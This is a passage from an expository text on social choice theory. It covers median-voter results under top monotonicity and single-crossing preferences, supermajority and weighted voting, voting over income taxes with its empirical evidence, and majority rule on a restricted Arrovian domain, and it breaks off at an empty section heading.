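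Top monotonicity is enough for the median result. Black's argument requires only the comparisons between the median favourite and the alternatives beyond it, not all of single-peakedness. Top monotonicity covers those comparisons because the median favourite is, by definition, some member's favourite.

Some profiles are top monotonic without being single-peaked or single-crossing. Barberà and Moreno give the example of three voters with the rankings xyzw, zwyx and wzxy, where the alternatives lie on a line in the order x, y, z, w. For each of x, y and z, some voter ranks it last of the three, so the profile isn't single-peaked. Each voter also disagrees with the other two about some pair, so it isn't single-crossing. It is top monotonic because z is the only favourite with alternatives on both sides, and the first voter prefers z to w while the third prefers z to x and y. The median favourite,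 z, beats each of the other alternatives by two votes to one.

Such patterns can arise when people have an alternative to a public service. In models of voting on taxes for public schools, a family that can buy private schooling may like a tax of zero, dislike a small tax that pays for schools it won't use, and like a higher tax that pays for schools good enough to use. Its preferences then have two peaks with a dip between them. Barberà and Moreno show that these preferences can still be top monotonic if, among other conditions, nobody's favourite tax lies in the region of the dip. Whether the conditions hold depends on the economic model.

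Barberà and Moreno's 2010 version of *Top monotonicity* also extends a form of the median result from simple majority rule to a large class of voting rules. *Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (2026) suggests that top monotonic profiles might support a new justification of the median rule, based on the rule's robustness, but leaves the question open.

If every alternative is somebody's favourite, top monotonicity is the same as single-peakedness, because its requirement then applies to every b. Barberà and Moreno acknowledge that they have little new to offer in that case. This equivalence gives another proof that single-crossing profiles of this kind are single-peaked.

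The weaker condition, top monotonicity, guarantees a winner but not a ranking. In another of Barberà and Moreno's examples, three voters have the rankings xywz, wzxy and wyzx. The only favourites, x and w, are at the two ends of the line x, y, z, w. No favourite lies between another favourite and a third alternative, so top monotonicity imposes no restriction. Any profile of strict rankings with only two favourites is top monotonic, because those two can always be placed at the ends.

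In this example w is the Condorcet winner, beating x and y by two votes to one and z unanimously. Among the other three, x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each by two votes to one. Removing an alternative preserves single-peakedness and single-crossing, but it may not preserve top monotonicity. Removing w here leaves the rankings xyz, zxy and yzx, which are Condorcet's original cycle.

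## Even electorates, indifferent voters and supermajorities

The representative voter theorem applies to an odd number of voters with strict rankings. Suppose instead that there are two voters, with the rankings xyz and zxy. Both prefer x to y, so x beats y. They disagree about the other two pairs, so y ties with z and z ties with x. The majority relation is therefore not transitive, since transitivity would require y to at least tie with x.

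This majority relation fails Arrow's requirement of full transitivity, but it is quasi-transitive because its only strict preference is for x over y. The group can still choose sensibly, since no alternative beats x or z. Adding voters doesn't help if their number stays even. Elkind and colleagues give an equivalent example with four voters, two for each ranking, and point out that it is both single-peaked and single-crossing.

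Barberà and Ehlers (2007) explain in *Free Triples, Large Indifference Classes and the Majority Rule* that quasi-transitivity guarantees that every set of alternatives contains an unbeaten one. Plott showed that it also makes the result independent of the order of votes, provided the group keeps tied alternatives in play. For example, if x beats y and z ties with both, x and z remain whether the first vote is between y and z or between x and z, because x eliminates y when they meet.

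The order matters again if a chair has to break each tie as it comes up. The chair could break the tie between x and z in favour of z, and then the tie between z and y in favour of y. The group would end up with y, although both voters prefer x to y.

### Two middle voters

Let there be 2k voters with strict rankings, numbered along a single-crossing order. The middle voters are k and k + 1. A majority prefers x to y exactly when both middle voters do. If both prefer x, the supporters of y are all to the left of voter k or all to the right of voter k + 1. There are at most k − 1 of them, so x wins. If the middle voters disagree, voters 1 to k prefer one alternative and voters k + 1 to 2k prefer the other, so the vote is tied.

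The strict majority preferences are therefore the ones that the two middle voters share. They are transitive, because if both middle voters prefer x to y and y to z, both also prefer x to z. Each middle voter's favourite is unbeaten, since nothing can beat it without that voter's support. If both have the same favourite, it is the Condorcet winner. An alternative can also be unbeaten without being either one's favourite. For example, if the middle voters have the rankings xyz and zyx, all three alternatives tie, so y is unbeaten.

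Ties can make the majority relation intransitive only if the two middle voters disagree about at least two pairs of alternatives. If they have the same ranking, the majority relation is that ranking. If they disagree about just one pair, those two alternatives must be next to each other in both rankings, and the majority relation is a transitive ranking with one tie. In the opening example the voters disagree about two pairs, because one ranks z below both x and y and the other ranks it above both.

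*Election Score Can Be Harder Than Winner* (2018) uses the middle voters to compute an alternative's Young score, the size of the largest group of voters in which that alternative is unbeaten. In a single-crossing profile, one can take each suitable voter or pair of voters as the middle and keep as many of the others as possible with equal numbers on both sides, instead of examining every possible group.

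### Always following the same side

A group can restore a full ranking by always following the lower-numbered middle voter, or always the higher-numbered one. The result is that voter's own ranking, so it is transitive, and it agrees with every strict majority. In the opening example, the lower-numbered voter's ranking is xyz and the higher-numbered voter's is zxy.

Following the lower of the two middle voters treats the alternatives unequally. "Lower" has a stable meaning only if the line of voters has a fixed direction, so suppose the alternatives x, y and z also have a fixed order from left to right. When the middle voters disagree about a pair, the lower one prefers the left-hand alternative, which therefore wins every tie. This means x can defeat z with only half of the votes, while z needs more than half to defeat x. If the alternatives are budgets in increasing order, the smaller budget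 wins every tie.

Exchanging x and z on both ballots reveals the bias. The rankings become zyx and xzy, and a rule that treated the alternatives equally would reverse its ranking of x and z. But the voter with xzy is now the lower one, so x still defeats z.

If committee members' preferences are always single-crossing when the members are ordered by age, the committee could instead adopt the ranking of the younger of the two middle members. This rule doesn't favour any alternative in advance, but it treats the voters unequally because the same member's ranking prevails every time.

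### Requiring more than a bare majority

Suppose an alternative needs at least q of the n votes to win, where q is more than half of n. With strict single-crossing rankings, x defeats y exactly when the voters at positions n − q + 1 and q both prefer x. With nine voters and a required majority of six, these are voters 4 and 6.

To see why, suppose x has at least six supporters. They form an unbroken block from one end of the line, so they include either voters 1 to 6 or voters 4 to 9. Both groups contain voters 4 and 6. Conversely, if voters 4 and 6 both prefer x, the supporters of y are all to the left of voter 4 or all to the right of voter 6. There are then at most three of them, so x has at least six supporters. The general proof is the same with q in place of six. For a bare majority, the formula gives the single median voter when n is odd and the two middle voters when n is even.

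The two deciding voters move apart as q rises, which makes the status quo harder to replace. If two voters further out both want a change, everyone between them wants it too, so any change that passes under a high requirement would also pass under a lower one, but not vice versa.

Suppose the nine voters' favourite budgets are 1 million, 2 million and so on up to 9 million, and each voter prefers whichever of two budgets is closer to their favourite. A voter whose favourite is equally far from both does not support a change.

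| Votes needed | Deciding voters | Budgets that no other can replace | Budgets that can replace 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 million only | between 2 and 8 million |
| 6 | 4 and 6 | 4 to 6 million | between 2 and 6 million |
| 7 | 3 and 7 | 3 to 7 million | between 2 and 4 million |
| 8 | 2 and 8 | 2 to 8 million | none |
| 9 | 1 and 9 | 1 to 9 million | none |

Only one of the deciding voters determines whether a given proposal passes. With six votes needed, an increase passes if voter 4 supports it, because voters 5 to 9 want larger budgets and will support it too. A cut passes if voter 6 supports it. A current budget of 5 million stays in place because voter 4 opposes any increase and voter 6 opposes any cut.

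This advantage depends on what happens when neither side has enough votes. *Special majorities rationalized* distinguishes asymmetrical rules, which keep the status quo in that case, from symmetrical rules, which require either side to reach the required majority to win. Symmetrical rules remove the bias towards the status quo but often give no verdict. On a single-crossing profile, they give no verdict exactly when the two deciding voters disagree.

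Raising the required majority doesn't by itself rule out cycles. If nine voters split evenly among Condorcet's rankings, xyz, yzx and zxy, every vote in the cycle is six to three, so the cycle remains even if six votes are required. On a single-crossing profile, the group's strict preferences are transitive whatever the requirement, because they are always the strict preferences shared by the same two voters.

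*Political Economy in a Changing World* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2015) extends this idea to other distributions of power. A winning coalition is a group with enough power to make a change. A quasi-median voter ranks no lower than the lowest member and no higher than the highest member of every winning coalition. When six of nine votes are needed, the quasi-median voters are 4, 5 and 6. Under unanimity, everyone is a quasi-median voter.

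In their model, a society can move from one political arrangement to another over time. They prove that, if every arrangement has a single quasi-median voter, the equilibrium is unique except in knife-edge cases. If some arrangement has more than one, there may be several equilibria. In one example, two players must agree on any move among arrangements A, B and C. Player 1 receives 20 from A, 5 from B and 10 from C, while player 2 receives 10, 5 and 20. Both want to leave B, but they disagree about where to go. If they care enough about the future, they move from B to A in one equilibrium and from B to C in another.

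### Weighted votes

Among shareholders and on some councils, some voters have more votes than others. The theorem still applies, because a voter with five votes can be treated as five identical voters placed next to each other in the ordering. The profile remains single-crossing, and the voter in the middle of the enlarged ordering is the weighted median.

The weighted median is the voter whose votes first bring the running total, counted from the left, above half of all votes. Fewer than half of the votes lie on each side of this voter, unless the running total equals exactly half at some point.

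Three shareholders have the rankings xyz, xzy and zyx. If they have 5, 2 and 4 votes, the running total passes half of the 11 votes at the second shareholder, so the majority's ranking is xzy. With 6, 2 and 3 votes, the first shareholder alone has a majority, and the ranking is xyz. With 5, 2 and 3 votes, the first shareholder has exactly half, so the first and second are both medians. They agree that x is best but disagree about y and z, which tie at five votes each.

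For a weighted supermajority, we count votes from each end of the voter ordering until the total reaches the required number. The two voters at whom the counts stop are the deciding pair, and x defeats y exactly when both prefer x to y.

### When voters are indifferent

Indifference can cause a different problem, even with an odd number of voters. Suppose that, of five voters, two prefer x to y, two are indifferent and one prefers y to x. In a single-crossing order, the indifferent voters stand between the other two groups, so voter 3, the median, is indifferent even though more voters prefer x than prefer y.

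Whether x wins depends on the definition of a majority. Duggan (2016), in *Preference exclusions for social rationality*, notes that Black required more than half of all voters to prefer the winner, whereas Arrow, Sen and Rothstein required only that more voters be for it than against it. By Black's definition, x and y tie because neither has three supporters. By the other definition, which Duggan calls relative majority rule, x wins by two votes to one.

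When the median voter has a strict preference, the definitions agree, because more than half of all the voters then support the alternative that voter prefers. Rothstein's theorem covers only this case, so the five-voter example doesn't contradict it. With an even number of voters, the theorem guarantees only that the alternative the representative voter prefers at least ties.

Under Black's definition, an odd electorate's majority relation matches the median voter's ranking, including ties. If the median is indifferent between x and y, each alternative's supporters all lie on one side of the median, so neither group can exceed half the electorate. The majority relation is therefore transitive. Duggan credits Rothstein, and Gans and Smart, with proving that the majority's preferences coincide with the median voter's. Under relative majority rule, they coincide only for pairs on which the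 median has a strict preference.

Rothstein's 1990 paper and Gans and Smart prove the weaker result that strict majority preferences are transitive under relative majority rule on single-crossing profiles. Ties may not be transitive, even with an odd number of voters. Suppose voter 1 ranks the alternatives xyz, voter 2 is indifferent among all three, and voter 3 likes z best and is indifferent between x and y. This profile is single-crossing in the order given. Under relative majority rule, x beats y by one vote to none, while z ties with both, just as in the opening example. Under Black's definition, no alternative has two supporters against another, so all three tie and the relation is transitive.

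Duggan shows that voters who are indifferent among all three alternatives cause this failure. If the number of voters is odd and no voter is indifferent among all three alternatives in any triple, relative majority rule gives a fully transitive relation on single-crossing profiles.

The choice of definition matters more for single-peaked preferences if they can have flat stretches, where a voter is indifferent between neighbouring alternatives. Suppose x, y and z lie on a line in that order. Two voters rank them xyz, one ranks them yzx, and two like z best and are indifferent between x and y. Under relative majority rule, x beats y by two votes to one, y beats z by three to two, and z beats x by three to two, which is a cycle. Under Black's definition, x and y tie, and y is unbeaten. Duggan uses a seven-voter example to make the same point, and shows that Black's definition never produces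 a strict cycle with such preferences. Single-crossing prevents strict cycles under both definitions.

Indifference can also prevent cycles. Barberà and Ehlers describe an election in which the voters are also the candidates and stand on a line. Each voter distinguishes only themselves, everyone to their left and everyone to their right, and may rank these three classes in any order. For any three candidates, the only voter who can tell all three apart is the candidate in the middle.

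Relative majority rule is then quasi-transitive for any number of voters. A voter who puts two of three candidates in the same class in effect gives each candidate either one point or none. Among such voters, a's margin over c is therefore a's margin over b plus b's margin over c. At most one voter ranks all three strictly, and that voter changes each margin by only one vote, so a still beats c whenever a beats b and b beats c.

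## Voting on an income tax

So far we have simply stated each voter's ranking. In a vote on an income tax, the rankings can follow from what the voters earn. Suppose the government takes the same share t of everyone's income and pays everyone an equal transfer, r(t), whose size depends on the rate. A voter with income y then consumes

(1 − t)y + r(t).

If the rate rises from t to t′, a voter with income y receives r(t′) − r(t) more in transfers and pays (t′ − t)y more in tax. The extra transfer is the same for everyone, but the extra tax grows with income, so the net gain falls as y rises. Any two rates therefore have a cut-off income, (r(t′) − r(t))/(t′ − t). Voters who earn less than this prefer the higher rate, and those who earn more prefer the lower one. Ordering the voters by income therefore makes the profile single-crossing, whatever the shape of r.

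### Three incomes and three tax rates

Suppose three voters earn 20, 30 and 100, and the possible tax rates are 0, 0.3 and 0.6, with transfers of 0, 8 and 22 per person. The average income is 50, so the two positive rates raise 15 and 30 per person. The transfers are smaller because running the tax costs 7 per person at the lower rate and 8 at the higher one.

| Income | Consumption at 0 | Consumption at 0.3 | Consumption at 0.6 | Ranking of the rates |
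|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 22 | 30 | 0.6, 0.3, 0 |
| 30 | 30 | 29 | 34 | 0.6, 0, 0.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 78 | 62 | 0, 0.3, 0.6 |

The voter with income 30 pays 9 in tax and gets back 8 at a rate of 0.3, but pays 18 and gets back 22 at a rate of 0.6. This voter therefore likes 0.3 least. The poorest voter likes 0 least and the richest likes 0.6 least. Since every rate is some voter's least preferred, the profile isn't single-peaked however the rates are ordered.

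If x, y and z stand for the rates 0.6, 0.3 and 0, the voters' rankings form the familiar profile xyz, xzy and zyx. The majority therefore ranks the rates as the voter with income 30 does, and 0.6 wins.

The cut-off incomes are about 26.7 for the choice between rates of 0 and 0.3, 36.7 for 0 and 0.6, and 46.7 for 0.3 and 0.6. Someone who earns 40 is between the last two cut-offs and ranks the rates 0, 0.6, 0.3. If the middle voter's income rose from 30 to 40 and the transfers stayed the same, the majority's choice would jump from 0.6 to 0, skipping 0.3, which is nobody's favourite at any income.

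Single-peakedness fails here because the first increase in the rate adds 8 to the transfer and the second adds 14. If each equal increase added less than the one before, every voter's consumption would rise to a single peak and then fall, or move in one direction throughout. Single-peakedness thus depends on how much money the tax raises at each rate, while single-crossing doesn't.

### Increasing differences and the Spence–Mirrlees condition

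Economists often describe voters by a type, a number such as income or productivity that differs between them. Utility has increasing differences if the gain from moving to a higher alternative rises with the voter's type. In the tax example, the gain from a higher rate falls with income, so the condition holds if we number the voters from richest to poorest. In that order, raising the rate from 0 to 0.6 changes their consumption by −38, 4 and 10. Because the gain only rises along the line of voters, it can go from negative to positive just once, at the cut between those who oppose the higher rate and those who favor it.

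Increasing differences is a stronger condition than single-crossing, because only the sign of each gain affects the rankings. If we measured the middle voter's consumption in units a tenth as large, the three gains would be −38, 40 and 10. They would no longer increase along the line, but every voter would rank the rates as before.

The Spence–Mirrlees condition, named after the economists Michael Spence and James Mirrlees, requires the marginal rate of substitution, the rate at which a voter would trade one good for another, to always rise or always fall with the voter's type. Here the trade is between a higher tax rate and a larger transfer. For each extra percentage point of tax, a voter with income 30 needs 0.3 more in transfers to be no worse off, and a voter with income 100 needs 1 more. On a graph with the tax rate on the horizontal axis and the transfer on the vertical axis, the combinations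 that a voter finds equally good form a straight line whose slope is the voter's income, so the lines of two voters with different incomes cross only once.

The argument also works when the voters' indifference lines are curved, as long as the richer voter's curve is steeper wherever the two meet. If a poorer voter finds two tax plans equally good, and the second has a higher rate and a larger transfer, then the richer voter prefers the first. The richer voter's indifference curve through the first plan rises above the poorer voter's and cannot come back down to it, because it would have to be the flatter of the two where they met. It therefore passes above the second plan, so the richer voter would need a larger transfer than that plan offers to like it as much as the first. Gans and Smart show that conditions of this kind imply, or are equivalent to, single-crossing defined by voters' rankings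 alone.

The same reasoning applies to choices other than taxes. Saporiti gives the example of a model by Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson in which a group decides how many votes future proposals will need to pass. The members don't yet know whether they will support those proposals, but some are more likely to than others. Members who are less likely to support change gain more from a stricter requirement, so preferences over the requirements are single-crossing when we order the members by that likelihood.

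### When people can choose how much to work

In the example, incomes stay the same whatever the tax, but in reality people may work less when they keep less of what they earn. Kevin Roberts showed in 1977 that the median-income voter is still decisive as long as the order of incomes is the same under every tax rate and transfer, even if incomes fall and the gaps between them change. He called this condition hierarchical adherence.

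The Spence–Mirrlees condition explains why the order of voters' incomes is what matters. A small tax increase costs a worker roughly the increase in the rate times their current income. Working slightly fewer hours hardly reduces this cost, because the worker has already chosen the hours at which they value a little more pay and a little more leisure equally. The transfer a voter needs to accept a higher rate therefore depends on their income under the tax plan in question. If one voter earns more than another under every plan, the higher earner's indifference curve is steeper wherever the two voters' curves meet, so their preferences are single-crossing.

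Meltzer and Richard (1981), in *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government*, gave a simple case in which Roberts's condition holds. People differ only in productivity, meaning how much they earn per hour, and consume more if they receive more unearned money. A more productive person may then choose shorter hours, but never so short that they earn less than someone less productive. People whose productivity is too low to make work worthwhile earn nothing, and all want the tax rate that yields the largest transfer.

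In 1975, Thomas Romer studied taxes with a single rate and set out conditions under which preferences are single-peaked when people choose how much to work. Without such conditions, preferences may not be single-peaked.

To see how, let ȳ be mean income and suppose that all revenue goes into the transfer, so that r(t) = tȳ. For a small increase in the rate, a voter with income y gains, per unit of increase,

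ȳ − y + t(dȳ/dt).

The first part, ȳ − y, is the voter's gain from paying less extra tax than the average person. The second part is usually negative, because people work less, which lowers mean income and the revenue from the existing tax. Preferences are single-peaked if the whole expression can turn from positive to negative but never back.

Suppose a voter always earns 10 less than the mean. Around a tax rate of 0.2, each extra percentage point reduces mean income by 1, or 100 per unit of t. The revenue loss is 0.2 × 100 = 20, which is more than 10, so the voter opposes an increase. Around a rate of 0.5, most people who were going to cut their hours have already done so, and each extra point reduces mean income by only 0.1, or 10 per unit of t. The revenue loss is 0.5 × 10 = 5, which is less than 10, so the voter supports an increase. The voter's utility therefore has a low point somewhere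 between the two rates.

Saporiti (2006), in *Strategic voting on single-crossing domains*, describes the same possibility in a version of Roberts's model where everyone who works cuts their hours by the same amount. Single-peakedness can fail if average hours drop steeply at first and then level off, but preferences remain single-crossing because the gaps between incomes never change.

### Mean income, median income and redistribution

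Meltzer and Richard wanted to explain why taxes and public spending had grown relative to income in many countries. Their decisive voter raises the tax rate until the expression above reaches zero, which happens when the revenue lost through reduced work equals the gap between mean income and the voter's own. A few very high incomes usually pull the mean above the median, so the median voter wants some redistribution, but doesn't equalise everyone's income because higher taxes reduce work. Even a decisive voter who has no job chooses a rate below 100 percent, since beyond some point higher rates shrink the transfer. A decisive voter whose productivity is average or higher chooses no tax.

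The prediction depends on the ratio of mean income to the decisive voter's income, which we can call m. Suppose that the transfer itself has no effect on work, and that everyone's income rises by e percent when the share they keep after tax rises by 1 percent. The decisive voter's best rate then satisfies

t/(1 − t) = (m − 1)/(em).

If e is 0.5 and mean income is 25 percent above the decisive voter's, the chosen rate is about 29 percent. If the mean is 50 percent above, the rate is 40 percent. When top incomes grow, a given tax rate raises more money per person but costs the median voter no more than before, so redistribution benefits that voter more.

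Meltzer and Richard derived a more general formula in which transfers also affect work. The chosen tax rate still rises with m if the percentage responses of income to taxes and transfers are constant. They expected this result to hold if those responses vary slightly, but it may not hold if they vary a lot.

Extending the vote to poorer people has a similar effect, because it lowers the decisive voter's income. Meltzer and Richard thought this helped explain the growth of government after countries dropped wealth and income requirements for voting. They argued that growth in the number of pensioners has the same effect, since pensioners favour transfers paid for by taxes on wages.

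In this model, greater inequality increases redistribution only if it raises the ratio of mean to median income. In the example with incomes of 20, 30 and 100, moving 10 from the poorest voter to the richest would make incomes more unequal, but the mean would still be 50 and the median 30, so the ratio would not change.

### Evidence on the median-income prediction

Cross-country tests of a link between inequality and redistribution have given mixed results. *Fairness and Direct Democracy* (Dhami and al-Nowaihi, 2006) lists Easterly and Rebelo (1993), Alesina and Rodrik (1994), Persson and Tabellini (1994) and Milanovic (2000) as supporting the link. Lindert (1996) and Perotti (1996) found no support for it. *Politics and Income Taxes* (Berliant and Boyer, 2022), which also surveys later work, describes the model's explanatory power as limited.

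One reply to the negative findings is that most tests measured the wrong incomes. The theory concerns inequality before taxes and transfers, but researchers mostly had data on disposable income, which is income after them. Heavy redistribution makes a country look equal on that measure. Milanovic found that taxes and transfers remove almost a third of the inequality in pre-tax incomes.

Dhami and al-Nowaihi illustrate the problem by comparing Sweden and the United States. Inequality of disposable income in Sweden is about 60 percent of the American level, yet Sweden spends about twice the share of national income on social programmes that the United States does. This looks like the opposite of what Meltzer and Richard predicted. But inequality before taxes and transfers is almost identical in the two countries. Using this better measure removes the contradiction but doesn't explain the large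 difference in social spending.

Their own explanation is that Swedes care more about fairness. They measured concern for fairness by the share of national income a country gives in aid through international bodies, which is about nine times as high in Sweden as in the United States. In a regression on 20 rich economies, pre-tax inequality explained redistribution better than inequality in disposable income, and the fairness measure also had a significant effect. Foreign aid is a crude measure of how voters feel about inequality at home, and the authors call the exercise illustrative because it covers so few countries.

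Experiments give more direct evidence that voters care about other people's incomes. Dhami and al-Nowaihi report that Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels had groups of three choose by majority vote between an equal division and a more efficient one. About twice as many people preferred the equal division. Jean-Robert Tyran and Rupert Sausgruber found that some rich participants voted for transfers to the poor at their own expense.

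The median result can survive such motives. Dhami and al-Nowaihi prove that a Condorcet winner still exists when voters dislike being either ahead of others or behind them. In the three-voter example, suppose each voter subtracts from their own consumption a fifth of the average amount by which the other two exceed it, counting anyone poorer as zero. At rate t, the voter with income 30 is 70(1 − t) behind the richest voter, so the average is 35(1 − t) and the deduction is 7(1 − t). This voter now ranks tax rates as a selfish voter with an income of 23 would, and so prefers 0.3 to 0. The other two behave like selfish voters with incomes of 11 and 100. The order of the voters hasn't changed, so the middle voter is still decisive.

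Other replies concern what people expect or believe. Someone with a low income may oppose high taxes because they expect to become richer. Alesina and George-Marios Angeletos proposed that Americans regard redistribution as less fair than Europeans do because more of them think effort, rather than luck, determines income. In both explanations, preferred tax rates depend less on current income than the simplest model assumes.

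The decisive voter may not be the one with the median income. In *Are Progressive Tax Rates Progressive Policy?* (2017), Oh cites research showing that policy generally responds more to the preferences of the rich. If so, the rich in effect have extra votes, and the weighted median income is higher than the unweighted one. Preferences could still be single-crossing, but the ratio of mean to median income would overstate the demand for redistribution. Meltzer and Richard acknowledged that many tests cannot distinguish the median voter from a voter elsewhere in the income distribution.

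A more serious problem arises if income doesn't put voters in the right order. Temple and Porter-Hudak (1995), in *Preferences For State Tax And Spending Policies*, used survey answers on whether people would pay more state tax for education and public aid. Willingness to pay followed a U shape or an inverted U as income rose. When rich and poor agree but people in the middle disagree with them, no single income level separates the two sides.

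Voting in two California referendums suggests a similar pattern. One proposed lowering the share of votes needed to pass local school bonds from 67 percent to 50 percent, and the other proposed lowering it to 55 percent. People appeared to vote according to the spending they expected under each rule, and the results suggest that the decisive voter under majority rule has a below-median income. That would make sense if some high-income voters had little interest in public schools and sided with poorer opponents of the spending. The referendums and the survey both concern spending on particular services, which people may value differently, so neither directly tests a vote on equal cash transfers.

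### When voters differ in both earning power and taste for leisure

Roberts's condition can fail if voters differ in more than their productivity. Suppose Ann can earn 100, Bob 40 and Carl 80. Ann and Bob don't mind working, but not working is worth 55 in consumption to Carl. The possible tax rates are again 0, 0.3 and 0.6, and this time all the revenue goes into equal transfers.

At a rate of 0.3, Carl keeps 56 of his earnings, so he narrowly prefers to work. Total income is 220, and each person receives 22 from the tax. At a rate of 0.6, he would keep only 32, so he stops working. Total income falls to 140, and each person receives 28. The table gives each voter's consumption, plus 55 for Carl when he doesn't work.

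| Voter | Value at 0 | Value at 0.3 | Value at 0.6 | Ranking of the rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 100 | 92 | 68 | 0, 0.3, 0.6 |
| Bob | 40 | 50 | 44 | 0.3, 0.6, 0 |
| Carl | 80 | 78 | 83 | 0.6, 0, 0.3 |

Ann and Carl prefer a tax rate of 0 to a rate of 0.3, Ann and Bob prefer 0.3 to 0.6, and Bob and Carl prefer 0.6 to 0. These majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle, even though everyone knows exactly how the tax works and the government's budget balances at each rate. Carl earns more than Bob at rates of 0 and 0.3 but less at 0.6, so the order of incomes depends on the tax.

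Differences in taste don't always have this effect. If Carl valued not working at only 30, he would work at all three rates. The transfers would be 0, 22 and 44, and his consumption would be 80, 78 and 76. He would rank the rates 0, 0.3, 0.6, as the majority would. He would also have the middle income at every rate, so Roberts's condition would hold.

De Donder studies voters who fall into separate groups, with preferences that are single-crossing within each group but not necessarily across groups. One group could be people who have the same taste for leisure but differ in productivity. He gives conditions on how the groups differ under which a Condorcet winner exists and majority preferences contain no cycle.

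### Voting on whole tax schedules

Real income taxes usually have several rates. A tax schedule sets the tax due at each income, and if voters can propose any schedule, cycles are easy to produce. Suppose a poor, a middle-income and a rich voter must together pay 12. They pay 0, 4 and 8 respectively under the first schedule, 4, 8 and 0 under the second, and 8, 0 and 4 under the third. The poor and middle-income voters prefer the first schedule to the second, the poor and rich voters prefer the second to the third, and the middle-income and rich voters prefer the third to the first. The cycle arises even though incomes are fixed, because each schedule places the largest burden on a different voter.

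One solution is to allow only tax schedules that cross at most once, so that one of any two takes less from lower incomes and the other takes less from higher incomes. Flat taxes with an exemption have this property. *Voting over flat taxes in an endowment economy* (1996) proves that a majority choice exists for such taxes when incomes are fixed, even though preferences aren't single-peaked.

For example, suppose three people with incomes of 10, 60 and 80 must raise 30 between them. With no exemption, the rate must be 20 percent, and the middle-income voter pays 12. If the first 10 of income is exempt, the rate must be 25 percent, and this voter pays 12.5. If the first 40 is exempt, the rate must be 50 percent, and this voter pays 10. The middle-income voter therefore likes the small exemption least. But income still provides a single-crossing order, because moving to a larger exemption and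 a higher rate always helps people below some income and hurts those above it, except that people who pay nothing either way are unaffected.

Gans and Smart applied the same idea to the case where people choose how much to work. Berliant and Boyer point out a difficulty with the test Gans and Smart used, which comes from Richard Hemming and Michael Keen. The test compares two tax schedules on the same set of pre-tax incomes. But when people can change their hours, each schedule leads to its own set of incomes, and the comparison might include incomes that never occur under either schedule.

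Brett and Weymark (2014), in *Citizen Candidates and Voting Over Incentive-Compatible Nonlinear Income Tax Schedules*, restrict the choice in another way, by having each candidate propose the schedule that would be best for someone of their own productivity, given that the budget must balance and people will adjust how much they work. A median-voter result is possible within this much smaller set. Berliant and Boyer report the objection that the median voter's schedule might still lose to one outside the set that is nobody's favourite but favours both the poorest and the richest.

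A third approach compares a proposed reform only with the existing tax. Felix Bierbrauer, Pierre Boyer and Andreas Peichl showed in 2021 that when the change in people's tax bills moves steadily in one direction as income rises, a majority gains from the reform if and only if the person with the median income does. The winners then form a block at one end of the income order, just as the supporters of an alternative do in a single-crossing profile. The result doesn't determine which of several popular reforms a country will adopt, and it doesn't rule out cycles among the reforms themselves.

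They also examined reforms of the US federal income tax and found that most fit this pattern. The most common kind was a tax cut that grew with income. Berliant and Boyer note that this may help explain the fall in top tax rates over the past 50 years, which is puzzling if a majority always wants to tax the rich more. If the tax system is efficient to begin with, a cut for the highest incomes alone would not win a majority, but a cut that also reached down to the median voter could.

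## A society with four admissible rankings: which of Arrow's conditions hold

The voters in the first tax example ranked the rates 0.6, 0.3 and 0 as xyz, xzy and zyx, and someone with an income of 40 would have ranked them zxy. As long as the transfers stay the same, no income leads to any other strict ranking. Someone who designs a voting rule for this society can therefore ignore the rankings yxz and yzx without knowing what anyone earns. The domain consists of

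xyz, xzy, zxy, zyx,

and each voter may hold any of the four. In this order they form a single-crossing sequence, so every profile made up of them is single-crossing too. We assume that the number of voters is odd.

### Checking the conditions one by one

By Arrow's theorem, no social welfare function meets all five of Arrow's conditions. On this domain, majority rule meets all of them except unrestricted domain, which we deliberately gave up.

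With three voters, giving up unrestricted domain leaves 64 of the 216 profiles of strict rankings. The two excluded rankings, yzx and yxz, both put y first. Three voters can produce a majority cycle only if they hold the rankings xyz, yzx and zxy, one each, or xzy, zyx and yxz, one each. Excluding yzx rules out the first set, and excluding yxz rules out the second. Excluding only one of the two rankings would leave half of the cyclic profiles in place.

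Society's preference is complete and transitive because it is the median voter's ranking. That ranking is always one of the four admissible ones, so the domain is "closed" in Puppe and Slinko's terminology. Majority rule also satisfies weak Pareto and independence, as it does on every domain.

Independence holds even though we need the voters' whole rankings to identify the median voter. A change of median voter cannot alter society's ranking of a pair unless some voter changes sides on that pair. In the second profile below, Ann and Bob have exchanged rankings, so Ann is now the median voter. Nobody has changed sides on x against z, and x still beats z.

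| | First profile | Second profile |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | xyz | xzy |
| Bob | xzy | xyz |
| Carl | zyx | zyx |
| Median voter | Bob | Ann |
| Majority's ranking | xzy | xzy |

The same two profiles show that there is no dictator, since everyone loses at least one vote. Ann loses the vote between y and z in the first profile, Bob loses it in the second, and Carl loses the vote between x and z in both. Every profile has a decisive voter, but it is not the same person in all of them.

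### Winning coalitions

Other rules besides majority rule also work here. They can be listed using a general theorem that Nehring and Puppe proved in *The Structure of Strategy-Proof Social Choice* and that Puppe and Slinko adapted to sets of rankings. The theorem covers monotone Arrovian aggregators. An Arrovian aggregator respects unanimity and independence and, in Puppe and Slinko's definition, always produces an admissible ranking. It is monotone if a voter who switches from y to x never causes x to lose to y. Arrow's theorem doesn't require monotonicity, but in *Abstract Arrowian Aggregation* Nehring and Puppe (2010) doubt that any rule without it would be of practical interest. They also know of no comparably simple description of the rules that violate it.

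We can describe every such rule by its winning coalitions for each pair of alternatives. A group is winning for y against z if society ranks y above z when all the group's members prefer y and everyone else prefers z. Adding members to a winning coalition leaves it winning. When a group disagrees with everyone else about a pair, exactly one side wins.

If a rule treats all voters alike, whether a group wins depends only on its size, so each list of winning coalitions can be replaced by the number of votes needed to win. With five voters, if y needs four votes to beat z, then z needs only two to beat y. The two numbers always add up to one more than the number of voters.

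Not every choice of winning coalitions works, because some preferences imply others on this domain.

| Preference | Admissible rankings that contain it |
|---|---|
| y above z | xyz |
| x above z | xyz, xzy |
| x above y | xyz, xzy, zxy |

Anyone who prefers y to z also prefers x to z, and anyone who prefers x to z also prefers x to y. The winning coalitions are order-preserving if any group that can put y above z can also put x above z, and any group that can put x above z can also put x above y. For rules that treat voters alike, this means the number of votes needed must never rise as we go down the table.

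By the theorem, the monotone Arrovian aggregators are exactly those given by an order-preserving choice of winning coalitions. The theorem holds for every closed Condorcet domain, including this one.

### Two sets of thresholds

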